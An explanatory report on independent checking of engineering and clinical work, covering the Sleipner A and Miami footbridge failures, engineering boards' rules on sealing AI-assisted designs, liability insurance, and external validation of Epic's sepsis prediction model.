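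The platform's designer had hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure, but other evidence supports their explanation. Their more detailed computer model, based on laboratory tests of reinforced concrete, predicted failure at 62 metres. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported that Statoil, the operator, also blamed design errors and a failed tricell. The builder ran its own investigation and tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

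Statoil needed a replacement quickly because it was losing perhaps $1 million a day in income from the gas field, and finding every fault in the software would have taken too long. The engineers went back to the slide-rule methods they had used for the first platforms of this type twenty years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole base by hand and the builders had finished most of it. The base was successfully joined to its deck in April 1993.

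### The joint that failed in Miami

The Florida International University footbridge was meant to link the campus with the neighbourhood across an eight-lane road. On 15 March 2018 its 53-metre main span, still under construction, fell onto the traffic below, killing six people and injuring ten. The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

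The bridge was a concrete truss with a single row of diagonal members between the deck and a canopy. If one joint gave way, no second row could take over the load. The joint that failed was at the north end, where a diagonal called member 11 came down to the deck at about 32 degrees. Member 11 pushed down on the deck, which clamped the joint together, and it also pushed outwards, which tried to slide the joint off the end of the bridge. The joint was safe as long as the sliding force stayed below

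0.9 × μ(A f + P)

Here A is the area of the steel bars that cross the joint, f is the strength of the steel, P is the permanent clamping force and μ is a friction factor, which the designer took as 1.0.

The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, made mistakes on both sides of the comparison, much as the designers of Sleipner A had. It used a sliding force of less than 4,450 kilonewtons. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the bridge in a different program and got between 8,000 and 8,200. FIGG's own model of the finished bridge had already given about 8,900, but FIGG sized the joint from two other models with lower results. The NTSB could not find out why.

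FIGG overestimated the joint's strength by misapplying a safety factor. The usual factor on a bridge's own weight is 1.25, but the weight clamping this joint helps to hold it, so increasing that weight in the calculation makes the joint look stronger. FIGG used 1.25 anyway, and included the weight of pedestrians who might not be there. Its figure for the joint's strength was about 20 percent higher than the federal one.

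As a result, the drawings showed 31 square centimetres of steel across the joint, about 84 square centimetres less than needed. The builder followed the drawings closely when placing the steel, and the concrete and steel passed their tests.

### What the reviewer left out

Florida required an outside firm to verify the design of an unusual bridge like this one, using different programs and methods from the designer's. FIGG first planned to give the review to another of its own offices. When the state objected, FIGG asked for bids, and the engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then cut its fee to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven, though the written scope of the review did not change.

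Louis Berger did use a different program. But the firm modelled only the finished bridge, as one structure, and calculated the forces in the members without checking the joints between them. It didn't analyse the stages of construction, so it never examined the span as it stood on the day of the collapse. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested checking the joints, but that the budget and time for this "was not agreed upon with the designer". The firm still certified that the plans complied with all state and federal requirements.

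The state had never approved Louis Berger for bridges of this complexity, although the state's website listed the firm as approved because of a clerical error. The rules required the reviewer to consider construction stages but did not specifically mention joints. The NTSB concluded that a rule requiring a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint might have prevented the collapse.

State engineers came closer than the reviewer to finding the problem. They told FIGG at a June 2016 meeting to pay particular attention to this kind of sliding force through every stage of tensioning the bridge, according to the state's draft minutes. FIGG replied that the final design would deal with it. The state reviewed the plans only at a high level and did no calculations of its own, because it relied on the independent review for them.

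### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February workers removed the temporary supports and heard a loud crack. The joint had split as soon as the span began to carry its own weight. The cracks grew much worse on 10 March, after a crew set the span over the road and released the tension in the steel rods inside member 11. Some cracks were soon more than 40 times as wide as the 0.4 millimetres engineers often accept in reinforced concrete.

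The builder sent photographs to FIGG and asked what to do. FIGG replied more than once that the cracks were not a safety issue. It decided to tighten the rods again, reasoning that this would return the bridge to an earlier, better condition. But at that angle, each extra kilonewton of clamping force came with about 1.6 kilonewtons of extra sliding force. With a friction factor of 1.0, tightening the rods did more harm than good, even before allowing for the damage the cracks had already done.

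On the morning of 15 March the engineer responsible for the design inspected the joint and then told a meeting that there was no safety concern. According to the inspection firm's minutes, he also said that "the cracks look more significant in person than on the photographs". The firm asked for a review of the repair plan before work began, but learned that preparations were already under way. The span fell just after the crew finished tightening the rods.

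All but two lanes of the road were open because no one with the power to close it did so. The inspection firm could have closed it together with the state and the university. But the state had no inspector on site, and the university, which was managing the project, had no licensed engineers on its staff. The designer also had the authority but saw no danger. Board member Bruce Landsberg wrote separately that every organisation seemed to have reasoned that if the responsible engineer said the bridge was fine, it must be fine. ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary on the NTSB's recommendations, stresses the importance of defining who is responsible for what on such projects.

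The cracks were evidence that did not come from a computer model, and they showed that the calculations were wrong, but FIGG's engineers gave more weight to the calculations. An AI that designs a bridge and never receives the site photographs could not do any better, and showing it the photographs would help little if the people on site then deferred to its answer.

### Independent checks in Britain and Germany

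Britain's system for checking highway structures grew out of four bridge failures in the early 1970s, in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria, all during construction. A since-superseded version of Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2025) sorts structures into four categories. For the simplest, the checker may be another engineer on the design team. Category 2 requires a separate team, which may work for the same firm. For Category 3, the highest, the designer proposes a separate organisation, and the approving authority must agree that it is competent.

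A Category 3 checker builds its own models and may not exchange calculation sheets with the designer, though the two can compare results as they go. The checker must also confirm that the drawings match the calculations. If the checker and designer can't settle a disagreement, it goes to the approving authority. Unlike Florida's rules, the checking clauses do not require the checker to use different software from the designer, but they make the checker responsible for the accuracy and suitability of its programs. They also don't set a fee or specify who pays it, so both depend on the project's contracts.

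In Germany, state authorities license checking engineers (*Prüfingenieure*) after assessing their experience and knowledge. These engineers check the calculations and drawings for larger or riskier buildings, often by running their own comparison calculations, and may inspect the work on site. The building authority appoints the checking engineer in some states, and the owner does in others. The owner pays either way, but the fee generally follows an official scale based on the structure's value and difficulty. This removes much of the pressure seen in Miami, where the designer chose the reviewer partly on price.

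It is hard to say how many errors any of these systems catch. When a checker finds an undersized beam, somebody corrects the drawing and usually no public record remains, whereas a collapse may lead to a report of more than a hundred pages. Failures are therefore a biased sample, because they include only the errors that got through. They show which kinds of error can get past a check, but not how often checks succeed, and the investigators in these two cases didn't try to estimate that. Researchers have measured more directly how often people notice a machine's mistakes, though in experiments on physicians.

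### If the designer and the checker use the same AI

A second opinion is much less useful if it comes from the same source as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a designer makes a serious error in 10 of every 1,000 designs and an independent checker catches nine in ten of those errors. On average, one faulty design gets through. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a tool that both of them use, and that the checker repeats all of those. If the checker still catches nine in ten of the others, an average of 5.5 faulty designs get through. A more careful checker would hardly help, because the five errors from the shared tool would get through even if the checker caught all the others.

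Some mistakes would still be caught. If the designer types the wrong span, a checker who enters it again from the drawings will get a different answer. Language models also vary from one attempt to the next, so some of their errors would show up as disagreements. The check is most likely to miss errors that the model makes consistently, such as misreading a certain type of support or leaving out the half-built stages of a bridge. It would also miss errors in the information that both the designer and the checker receive, such as a wrong load in the client's brief.

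Sleipner A fits this pattern. A checker with the same software and a similar mesh would have calculated the same shear force, which was too low. A checker with better software would have corrected the force but still overestimated the wall's strength by following the published code.

The Miami bridge fits it less well. The reviewer, Louis Berger, used different software, as the rules required, but missed the error because the firm never calculated the joint. A reviewer using FIGG's own software would quite possibly have found the error by modelling the half-built span and checking the joint. AI might have helped, since Louis Berger blamed a lack of time and money for what it left out, and an agent can run an extra analysis cheaply. Somebody would still have had to ask for the right analysis, and most agents researchers have tested so far do not design connections.

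Engineers who favour AI design can reply that they can arrange an independent check. The checker could use another company's language model, a different physics solver and a separate reading of the drawings. The four federal models of the Miami bridge are a good precedent. Four people produced them with four programs, and their results for the sliding force at the failed joint differed by only about 2 percent. Collins and colleagues argue that simple hand calculations can always supply most of the important numbers, however complex the structure. The second Sleipner base is strong evidence for that.

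This reply is right about solvers, but changing the language model may not be enough. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share misconceptions. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a stronger one, the share of accepted designs that broke the rules barely fell. A hand calculation is more independent of the AI, because an engineer can use the loads to work out what the supports must carry without seeing the AI's output.

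Hand checks are also too slow to do at several thousand places on a structure. If AI multiplies the number of designs, engineers will have to be more selective, and they will be tempted to let the software choose what they look at, as the engineers on Sleipner A did. A checker could instead choose some places from the drawings before seeing any results, and add a few at random. Firms would then need to keep enough engineers who can do the calculation by hand, as Norway still had in 1991.

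## The engineer's seal when AI has done the design

If a building fails, the licensing board will question the engineer who sealed the drawings, whoever or whatever did the calculations. Regulators in the United States and Canada have so far treated AI as a tool, so the engineer who seals the work remains responsible for it. This approach assumes that the engineer has understood the design, which is harder to ensure when software can produce designs faster than anyone can check them.

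### What responsible charge requires

A seal certifies that the engineer was in responsible charge. Under *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists, 2023), this means the engineer must make the engineering decisions, or review and approve them before anyone acts on them. These decisions include which alternatives to compare, which design standards and materials to use, and what goes into the plans and calculations. If someone else recommends a design criterion, the engineer must first decide whether it applies to the project.

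To judge whether an engineer was in responsible charge, the board considers whether they can answer questions from other licensed engineers competent in the same field. These would cover matters such as the methods of analysis, the choice of materials and the cost of alternatives. The answers must "leave little question as to the engineer's technical knowledge" of the work. The engineer must show that they made or approved each decision and knew enough to do so, but need not win an argument about it.

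For a five-storey office block, the questions might be why the bracing is on the north side, or what keeps the columns upright before the floors are in. An engineer who could say only that the software generated the layout and that it passed the code check would fail the test.

The same section of the California Code of Regulations, *Responsible Charge*, excludes financial liability from the term, so being in responsible charge does not settle who pays for a failure.

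### What the boards have said about AI

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) that its existing rules were enough. Texas engineers may use AI as they would any other software, provided they review the output, protect the client's data and take on only work they are already competent to do.

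The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards, adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. It describes AI as a tool that assists professional judgement but does not replace it. Under the statement, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility, must perform "independent checks" on AI output, and should be able to document the methods, data and assumptions behind that output. Because the licensee performs these checks, they are a weaker safeguard than a review by engineers who did not produce the design.

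The statement does not bind engineers by itself, so it also urges each board to write its own rules or guidelines. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors (2026) sent the statement to licensees in January under the heading *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* and explained that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board had noticed that more engineers and surveyors across the country were using AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

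North Carolina had already gone further. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors tells licensees to verify the data they give an AI, validate the output, and keep records of both. They must already be competent in the type of project and capable of reproducing the output without any AI program. An engineer could presumably do that with ordinary finite element software rather than thousands of hand calculations, but the requirement rules out anyone who could not have designed the building without AI. It tests skill better than attention, since an engineer capable of reproducing a design may still seal it after a quick look.

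The most detailed of these documents is a Canadian one, the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL) approved in May. Engineers must test an AI tool on problems with known answers, find out where it fails, and record which version they used. Because nobody can inspect the reasoning inside most language models, PEGNL expects closer human review. For high-risk work such as structural design, it requires safeguards like manual checks. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against the evidence or one's own judgement. An engineer who ignores the guideline may face discipline and cannot use the software as a defence.

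Even this guideline is vague about what counts as verification. It requires engineers to verify AI output independently "using traditional methods or professional judgment". A separate calculation clearly qualifies, but an engineer in a hurry could argue that reading the drawings and relying on experience does too.

Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, argues in NCEES's newsletter *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool for the job and whether the engineer used it properly, under professional oversight, while accepting full responsibility. She is not a licensed engineer but has worked in construction and forensic engineering for more than 25 years. She warns that the law will lag behind the technology and sees creating guardrails as the main task. She also advises firms to use AI for scheduling, summaries and other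 office tasks before using it on anything an engineer will seal. This is sensible advice, but Idaho's letter suggests that some engineers have gone straight to using AI on sealed work.

### Reviewing a design after the AI has finished it

An engineer who only reads a finished AI design may not be in responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body whose opinions are not law, took roughly this view in its ethics opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

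The opinion concerns an environmental engineer, Engineer A, who has just lost the help of a retired mentor. Engineer A uses AI to draft a groundwater report and then checks its facts against journal articles. Engineer A also uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, but gives these only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

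NSPE's ethics board accepted the use of AI in both cases. It criticised Engineer A for putting the client's private information into the AI software and for leaving out technical citations, but thought Engineer A had reviewed the report thoroughly. More seriously, the board found that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge and had acted unethically by sealing the plans after so little checking.

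The board relied on NSPE's own definition, which requires an engineer to be actively involved from conception to completion. Reviewing documents afterwards, without having helped develop them, is not enough. California's rule seems more permissive, since it lets an engineer review and approve decisions that others have made. An engineer who gives an agent a one-page brief and receives a complete building design might satisfy California's rule after a very thorough review, but would have trouble meeting NSPE's definition. Setting the constraints at the start and approving the layout before the agent sizes the members would fit both definitions much better.

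NSPE and PEGNL also disagree about disclosure. NSPE's board found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they used AI unless the contract requires it, though it favoured openness when AI does a substantial part of the work. PEGNL requires disclosure whenever AI materially influences what the client receives.

The ethics board compares supervising AI to supervising an intern, and Texas compares AI to other software, but both comparisons have limits. Ordinary analysis software calculates the forces in a layout that an engineer has chosen, whereas an agent may choose the layout, which is one of the decisions that California assigns to the engineer. An intern may also choose a layout, but will take days or weeks to do it, which gives the supervisor time to ask questions.

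### Ten designs a week

Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to check a mid-sized building properly and works 40 hours a week with no meetings or site visits. Each building is different. The time might divide up as follows.

| Part of the check | Hours |
|---|---|
| Confirm the brief, the loads and the soil data | 3 |
| Follow the forces through the layout to the ground | 2 |
| Build and run a separate, simpler model | 6 |
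| Check the members and connections | 5 |
| Compare drawings with calculations and consider each construction stage | 4 |
| Total | 20 |

The engineer can check two designs a week. If the firm's software produces ten, checking them all takes 200 hours, or five engineers.

With three designs a week, the engineer has a little over 13 hours for each. That covers the loads, the layout and the separate model, but leaves only about two hours for members and connections and no time for the drawings or the construction stages. The outside reviewer of the Miami footbridge skipped the connections and the construction stages. With ten designs a week, the engineer has four hours for each and runs out of time halfway through tracing the forces to the ground.

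On these assumptions, the seal starts to lose its meaning at the third design each week, because the engineer could answer only some of California's questions about it. By the tenth, they could explain little more than where the loads came from.

The damage depends on how often the software is wrong. At the rates in the earlier illustration, 10 designs in every 1,000 contain a serious error, and a proper check catches nine in ten of those. Over a 50-week year the software produces 500 designs, five of them with a serious error. Five engineers who check everything will miss one serious error about every two years. One engineer who checks two designs a week properly and seals the other eight unread will miss about four a year. All 500 designs carry the same seal, so a client cannot tell which 100 the engineer checked.

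Two things could raise the limit. The first is repetition. If all ten designs are versions of one warehouse, the engineer might spend 20 hours on the first and two hours on each of the others, for a total of 38. California expressly lets a new engineer take charge of adapting an earlier design to a specific site, as long as that engineer takes responsibility for the decisions.

Better checking software would also help, but even if it did all the work in the last two rows of the table, the engineer would still need 11 hours for each design and could check only three a week. Assuming the software could do that is generous, because those rows include the connections. To get down to four hours, the engineer would have to give up the separate model, which is the part of the check most likely to reveal that the software has analysed the wrong structure.

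None of the boards' documents sets minimum hours for checking a design or a maximum number of seals. That may be wise, since 20 hours is too long for a garage and far too short for a hospital. But it leaves the engineer and whoever sets the engineer's workload to decide when a check is sufficient.

### Why keep one named person

An engineer who must seal a design has a personal reason to refuse a doubtful one, even if the firm wants the drawings released quickly, because the engineer could lose the right to practise. Suspending a software company's product would not have quite the same effect on the person deciding whether to release such a design.

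The rule also means that the people harmed do not have to work out why a language model chose the wrong bracing. Without it, the design firm could blame the company that sold the agent, which could blame the company that trained the model. PEGNL does not accept software as a defence, which rules out that argument, at least in disciplinary proceedings.

Another advantage is that the rule does not depend on a definition of AI. A rule written for the language models of 2026 might be out of date by 2028. NSPE's ethics board applied the existing rule to computer-aided design in 1990 and concluded that engineers could seal documents prepared that way under their direction and control.

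If engineers follow the rule, it also limits how much unchecked work reaches a building site. The firm in the example would have to hire four more engineers or leave eight designs a week unsealed. It would lose the part of its AI savings that came from skipping the check.

### How the seal could become a formality

Boards rarely ask an engineer California's questions until somebody complains, and people have no reason to complain about a sound design, even if nobody understood it. Even crude abuses can go on for a long time. According to ENR's *Florida Board*, a son forged his engineer father's signature hundreds of times. The investigation began after a contractor or agency noticed irregularities in inspection reports and complained about the father, who had died in 2018.

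Engineers already break the rules by sealing other people's work without supervising it. *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, a review of cases from 2024 and 2025 by the course provider PDH-Pro, lists this among the most common violations. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* describes a case in the US Virgin Islands, where an engineer testified that his only part in a set of land surveys was letting another man use his seal. The engineer had no surveyor's licence and had never visited the properties. The other man, who told the board that "everyone does it", had put a copy of the seal in the template for all his survey drawings.

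No board appears to have published a decision disciplining an engineer over AI-assisted work. Engineers therefore have guidelines but no precedent for judging whether four hours of review would be enough.

The legal standard of care could also fall. California defines negligence as failing to use the care that licensed engineers in good standing ordinarily use in similar cases. If most engineers come to spend four hours reviewing an AI design, that starts to look like ordinary care. Price competition encourages shorter reviews. The firm that reviewed the Miami bridge cut its fee almost in half to win the job, and said afterwards that it had lacked the money and time to check the joints.

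Engineers' skills may also decline. North Carolina's test relies on engineers who can do the work without AI, a skill people mostly learn through practice. Insurers already report that firms are losing experienced staff and moving younger engineers into demanding roles sooner.

Having one responsible person can also make everyone else less careful, as it seems to have done in Miami. A contractor who sees a seal on an AI design may assume the design is safe, even if the engineer spent only four hours on it.

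The argument that the standard of care is slipping works well for negligence but less well for responsible charge. California's questions test what an engineer knows about a particular design, so it doesn't help that other engineers know just as little about theirs. An engineer could meet the ordinary standard of care and still fail that test. The board's rule is therefore strong enough to keep the seal from becoming a formality, but the board would have to ask the questions before anything goes wrong, for instance by picking sealed designs at random and interviewing the engineers. If boards keep waiting for complaints, the critics will probably be proved right.

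In its position statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), NSPE also argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would make a second person responsible for a design, though the maker of a general-purpose language model may never learn that somebody used it to size a beam.

### Whether the engineer's insurance will pay

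The right to sue an engineer is worth much less if the engineer has no professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in an engineer's services. Nearly all the insurers surveyed for NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) described the market for this insurance as stable. They were starting to ask how firms supervise and review AI-assisted work, though most underwriters had not yet made AI a formal criterion. Errors from insufficient oversight were already a common cause of losses that reached the policy limit. In 2026 the insurance broker Lockton also reported stable terms and closer scrutiny of firms' AI controls, in *Architects & engineers professional liability (A&E)*.

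Insurers could do some of the work that boards leave undone by asking these questions every year and charging higher premiums for bad answers.

Most of the reported AI exclusions concern a different policy, general liability, which covers injuries and damage arising from a business's ordinary operations. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional clauses from ISO, which writes standard wording for American insurers. Two of them remove cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Insurers had 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force by August, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

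It is less clear whether the exclusions have reached engineers' professional policies, which are a type of errors-and-omissions insurance. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through errors-and-omissions policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes this spread as something businesses should expect soon. Neither source gives a figure for engineers.

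AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI from standard corporate liability policies. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no immediate plans to do so. If Berkley's wording appeared in an engineer's professional policy, the engineer might lose cover for a faulty beam because AI had drafted part of the calculation report. Firms would then have a strong reason to hide their use of AI, which PEGNL is telling them to disclose.

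### When the building department uses AI too

A city's plan examiner, who usually checks the drawings against the building code before construction starts, could also use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101*, written for the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, Longo, Shannon and colleagues (2026) imagine a city that uses it to process and sort permit applications. The system might waste the owner's time and money by rejecting a sound design, or endanger the occupants by missing a safety problem. The software vendor, the city or the individual examiner could be responsible for such errors, and Longo and colleagues advise settling which before the city adopts the system.

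They expect that cities will often treat the AI's decisions as recommendations for a person to approve. This makes it clear who is responsible, but they acknowledge that it limits how much work the city can automate. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often a real system would miss something.

Like the engineer, the examiner would have less time for each design. If firms submit five times as many designs and the city hires no more examiners, each application gets a fifth of the time. AI could make up some of the difference by finding missing fire exits or beams that exceed the code's limits. It would be much less likely to notice a wrong load in the client's brief, like the one on the storage-room beam. An examiner might catch that by asking what the owner plans to store, unless the AI's approval has already persuaded them to move on.

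## The Epic sepsis model, a hospital alert adopted before independent testing

No licensed professional has to seal a hospital alert before it goes into use. Hundreds of American hospitals began using a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, which supplied their electronic records, when most of the evidence for its accuracy came from Epic. Federal rules let them do this without FDA review. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the alert on their own hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

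### What goes into the score

Epic built the first version of the model from the records of 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It uses demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures, according to Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. The method, logistic regression, gives each item a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100:

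score = 100 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an item from the record, such as the patient's pulse, and each b is the weight Epic calculated for it from past patients' data. At Michigan the software updated the score every 15 minutes. A hospital chooses a threshold, and the system alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it.

Hospitals had good reason to want a sepsis alert, because sepsis is hard to recognise early and federal agencies judge hospitals partly on how they deal with it. Researchers had built many other sepsis models, but few hospitals had adopted them. Epic could put its alert inside the records that clinicians already had open, and 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems used those records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

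Epic's internal documentation gave the model's AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic published its accuracy figures on a website for hospital customers, so outside scientists could not easily check them.

In an early test at five Colorado hospitals, Bennett and colleagues found that the model had an AUROC of 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. One of the study's nine authors worked for Epic. But the model's score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that clinicians often order because they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

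### The Michigan test

In an external validation, people other than a model's maker test it on patients and sites it wasn't built on. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

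The team also looked at what would happen if the hospital set the threshold at 6, within the range Epic recommended. In the table below, the counts of sepsis cases are exact, and the other counts are calculated from the alert rate of 18 percent.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,080 | about 6,920 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,820 | about 31,530 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

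The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. About 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff assessing each patient once would have had to assess roughly eight to find one case. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments for each case.

Even the 843 correct alerts were less useful than they look. Healthcare Innovation reports that only 183 of them were for patients who had not received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis. Clinicians had treated the other 660 patients within that time. An alert might still have brought some of those treatments forward by an hour or two, which matters in sepsis, but it would not have found a patient whom the staff had overlooked.

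Clinicians also gave timely antibiotics to 60 percent of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed. The other 680 or so received neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. By these figures, the model flagged about 39 percent of the septic patients whom clinicians treated in time, but only about 21 percent of those whom they did not, and this second group most needed a second check.

### Epic's reply, and what counts as sepsis

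Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It objected that the threshold was hypothetical and low enough for an emergency team that wants to check many patients, and that nurses and attending physicians would need a higher one. Epic said each health system has to tune the threshold to its own needs. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

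A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model, which caught only a third of the cases, would have missed even more. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain why Epic reported at least 0.76 and Michigan found 0.63. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, since some of them might have died, but it flagged about 38 stays for each of the 183.

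The gap in AUROC had more to do with how each side defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, the diagnoses a hospital lists when it bills an insurer. Karandeep Singh, a physician who helped lead the Michigan study, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic's definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning, though its analysis was not mistaken.

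The definition of sepsis can make a large difference to a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later applied three clinical definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The three definitions gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases of sepsis, and AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 for the revised version of Epic's model. For the original version, they cite a study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The Colorado hospitals also used codes but got only 0.73.

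Epic's figures may therefore have been about right for predicting which patients a hospital would eventually bill for sepsis, but a nurse needs to know which patients are developing it now.

### When the model relies on the clinician

The original model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise an alert because a physician had already suspected an infection. A better definition of sepsis would not fix this problem. Suppose the woman recovering from bowel surgery has a z of −3.25, which gives a score of 4. A physician examines her, suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. If the order has a weight of 1 (an invented figure), z rises to −2.25 and the score to 10, which is above the threshold of 6, although nothing about her body has changed. If she meets the formal criteria for sepsis three hours later, a researcher will count the alert as a correct early warning, even though the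 physician suspected an infection before the alert.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from data leakage, a familiar error in which developers test a model with information that would not have existed at the time of the prediction. The antibiotic order was already in the record, so it was a legitimate input. But the order reflects the physician's judgement, so a good score on patients with such an order does not show that the model would work before anyone suspects sepsis.

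Such clues can be surprisingly informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, these models came close to the published performance of models that had the full record.

In a study in *NEJM AI*, Michigan researchers tested whether Epic's original model relied on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when they used every score from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores that came after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. The drop doesn't precisely measure how much the model relied on clinicians, because excluding the later scores also changes the mix of patients and the time left before sepsis.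 Still, the result suggests that the model would be of little use to a hospital that bought it to find unsuspected sepsis.

Other hospitals found that the model was late. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, studied 60,507 admissions and found that the model took longer to turn positive than two of the simple checklists hospitals already used. EHRIntelligence reported that, at the higher and more accurate thresholds, clinicians had first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached them.

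An alert like this is no more independent than a design reviewer who borrows the designer's software.

Yang and colleagues want hospitals to check, before deploying a model, whether the information it depends on will exist when staff most need help and whether anyone has tested it under those conditions. They propose a demanding test for any claim that a model recognises a change before clinicians do. Expert reviewers would see each patient's record only as it stood at a given hour and judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. Researchers would then compare the time of the model's alert with the time of the first recorded suspicion. Clinicians would not see the alerts during the test, so the alerts could not affect what they did. The test would take a lot of expert time, though the reviewers could work on a sample.

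### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A hospital can retrain it on data from its own patients. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis from billing codes to Sepsis-3, clinical criteria that require both a suspected infection and failing organs.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one. In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), a team that again included Singh, published the first external validation of the new version across several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The team followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model before switching it on. To compare the sites, they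 set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60 percent of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
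| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 when run silently on the same patients. The new version also performs much better before clinicians act, meaning before they first order antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture to look for infection. Its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

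Dutta and colleagues found more mixed results in Massachusetts, where the model ran without showing its scores to anyone. Removing scores that followed an order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but removing those that followed the first lactate order cut the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that the model did not lose significant accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. A measure of the alerts' precision rose at the same time, so removing those scores had probably changed which patients were in the sample.

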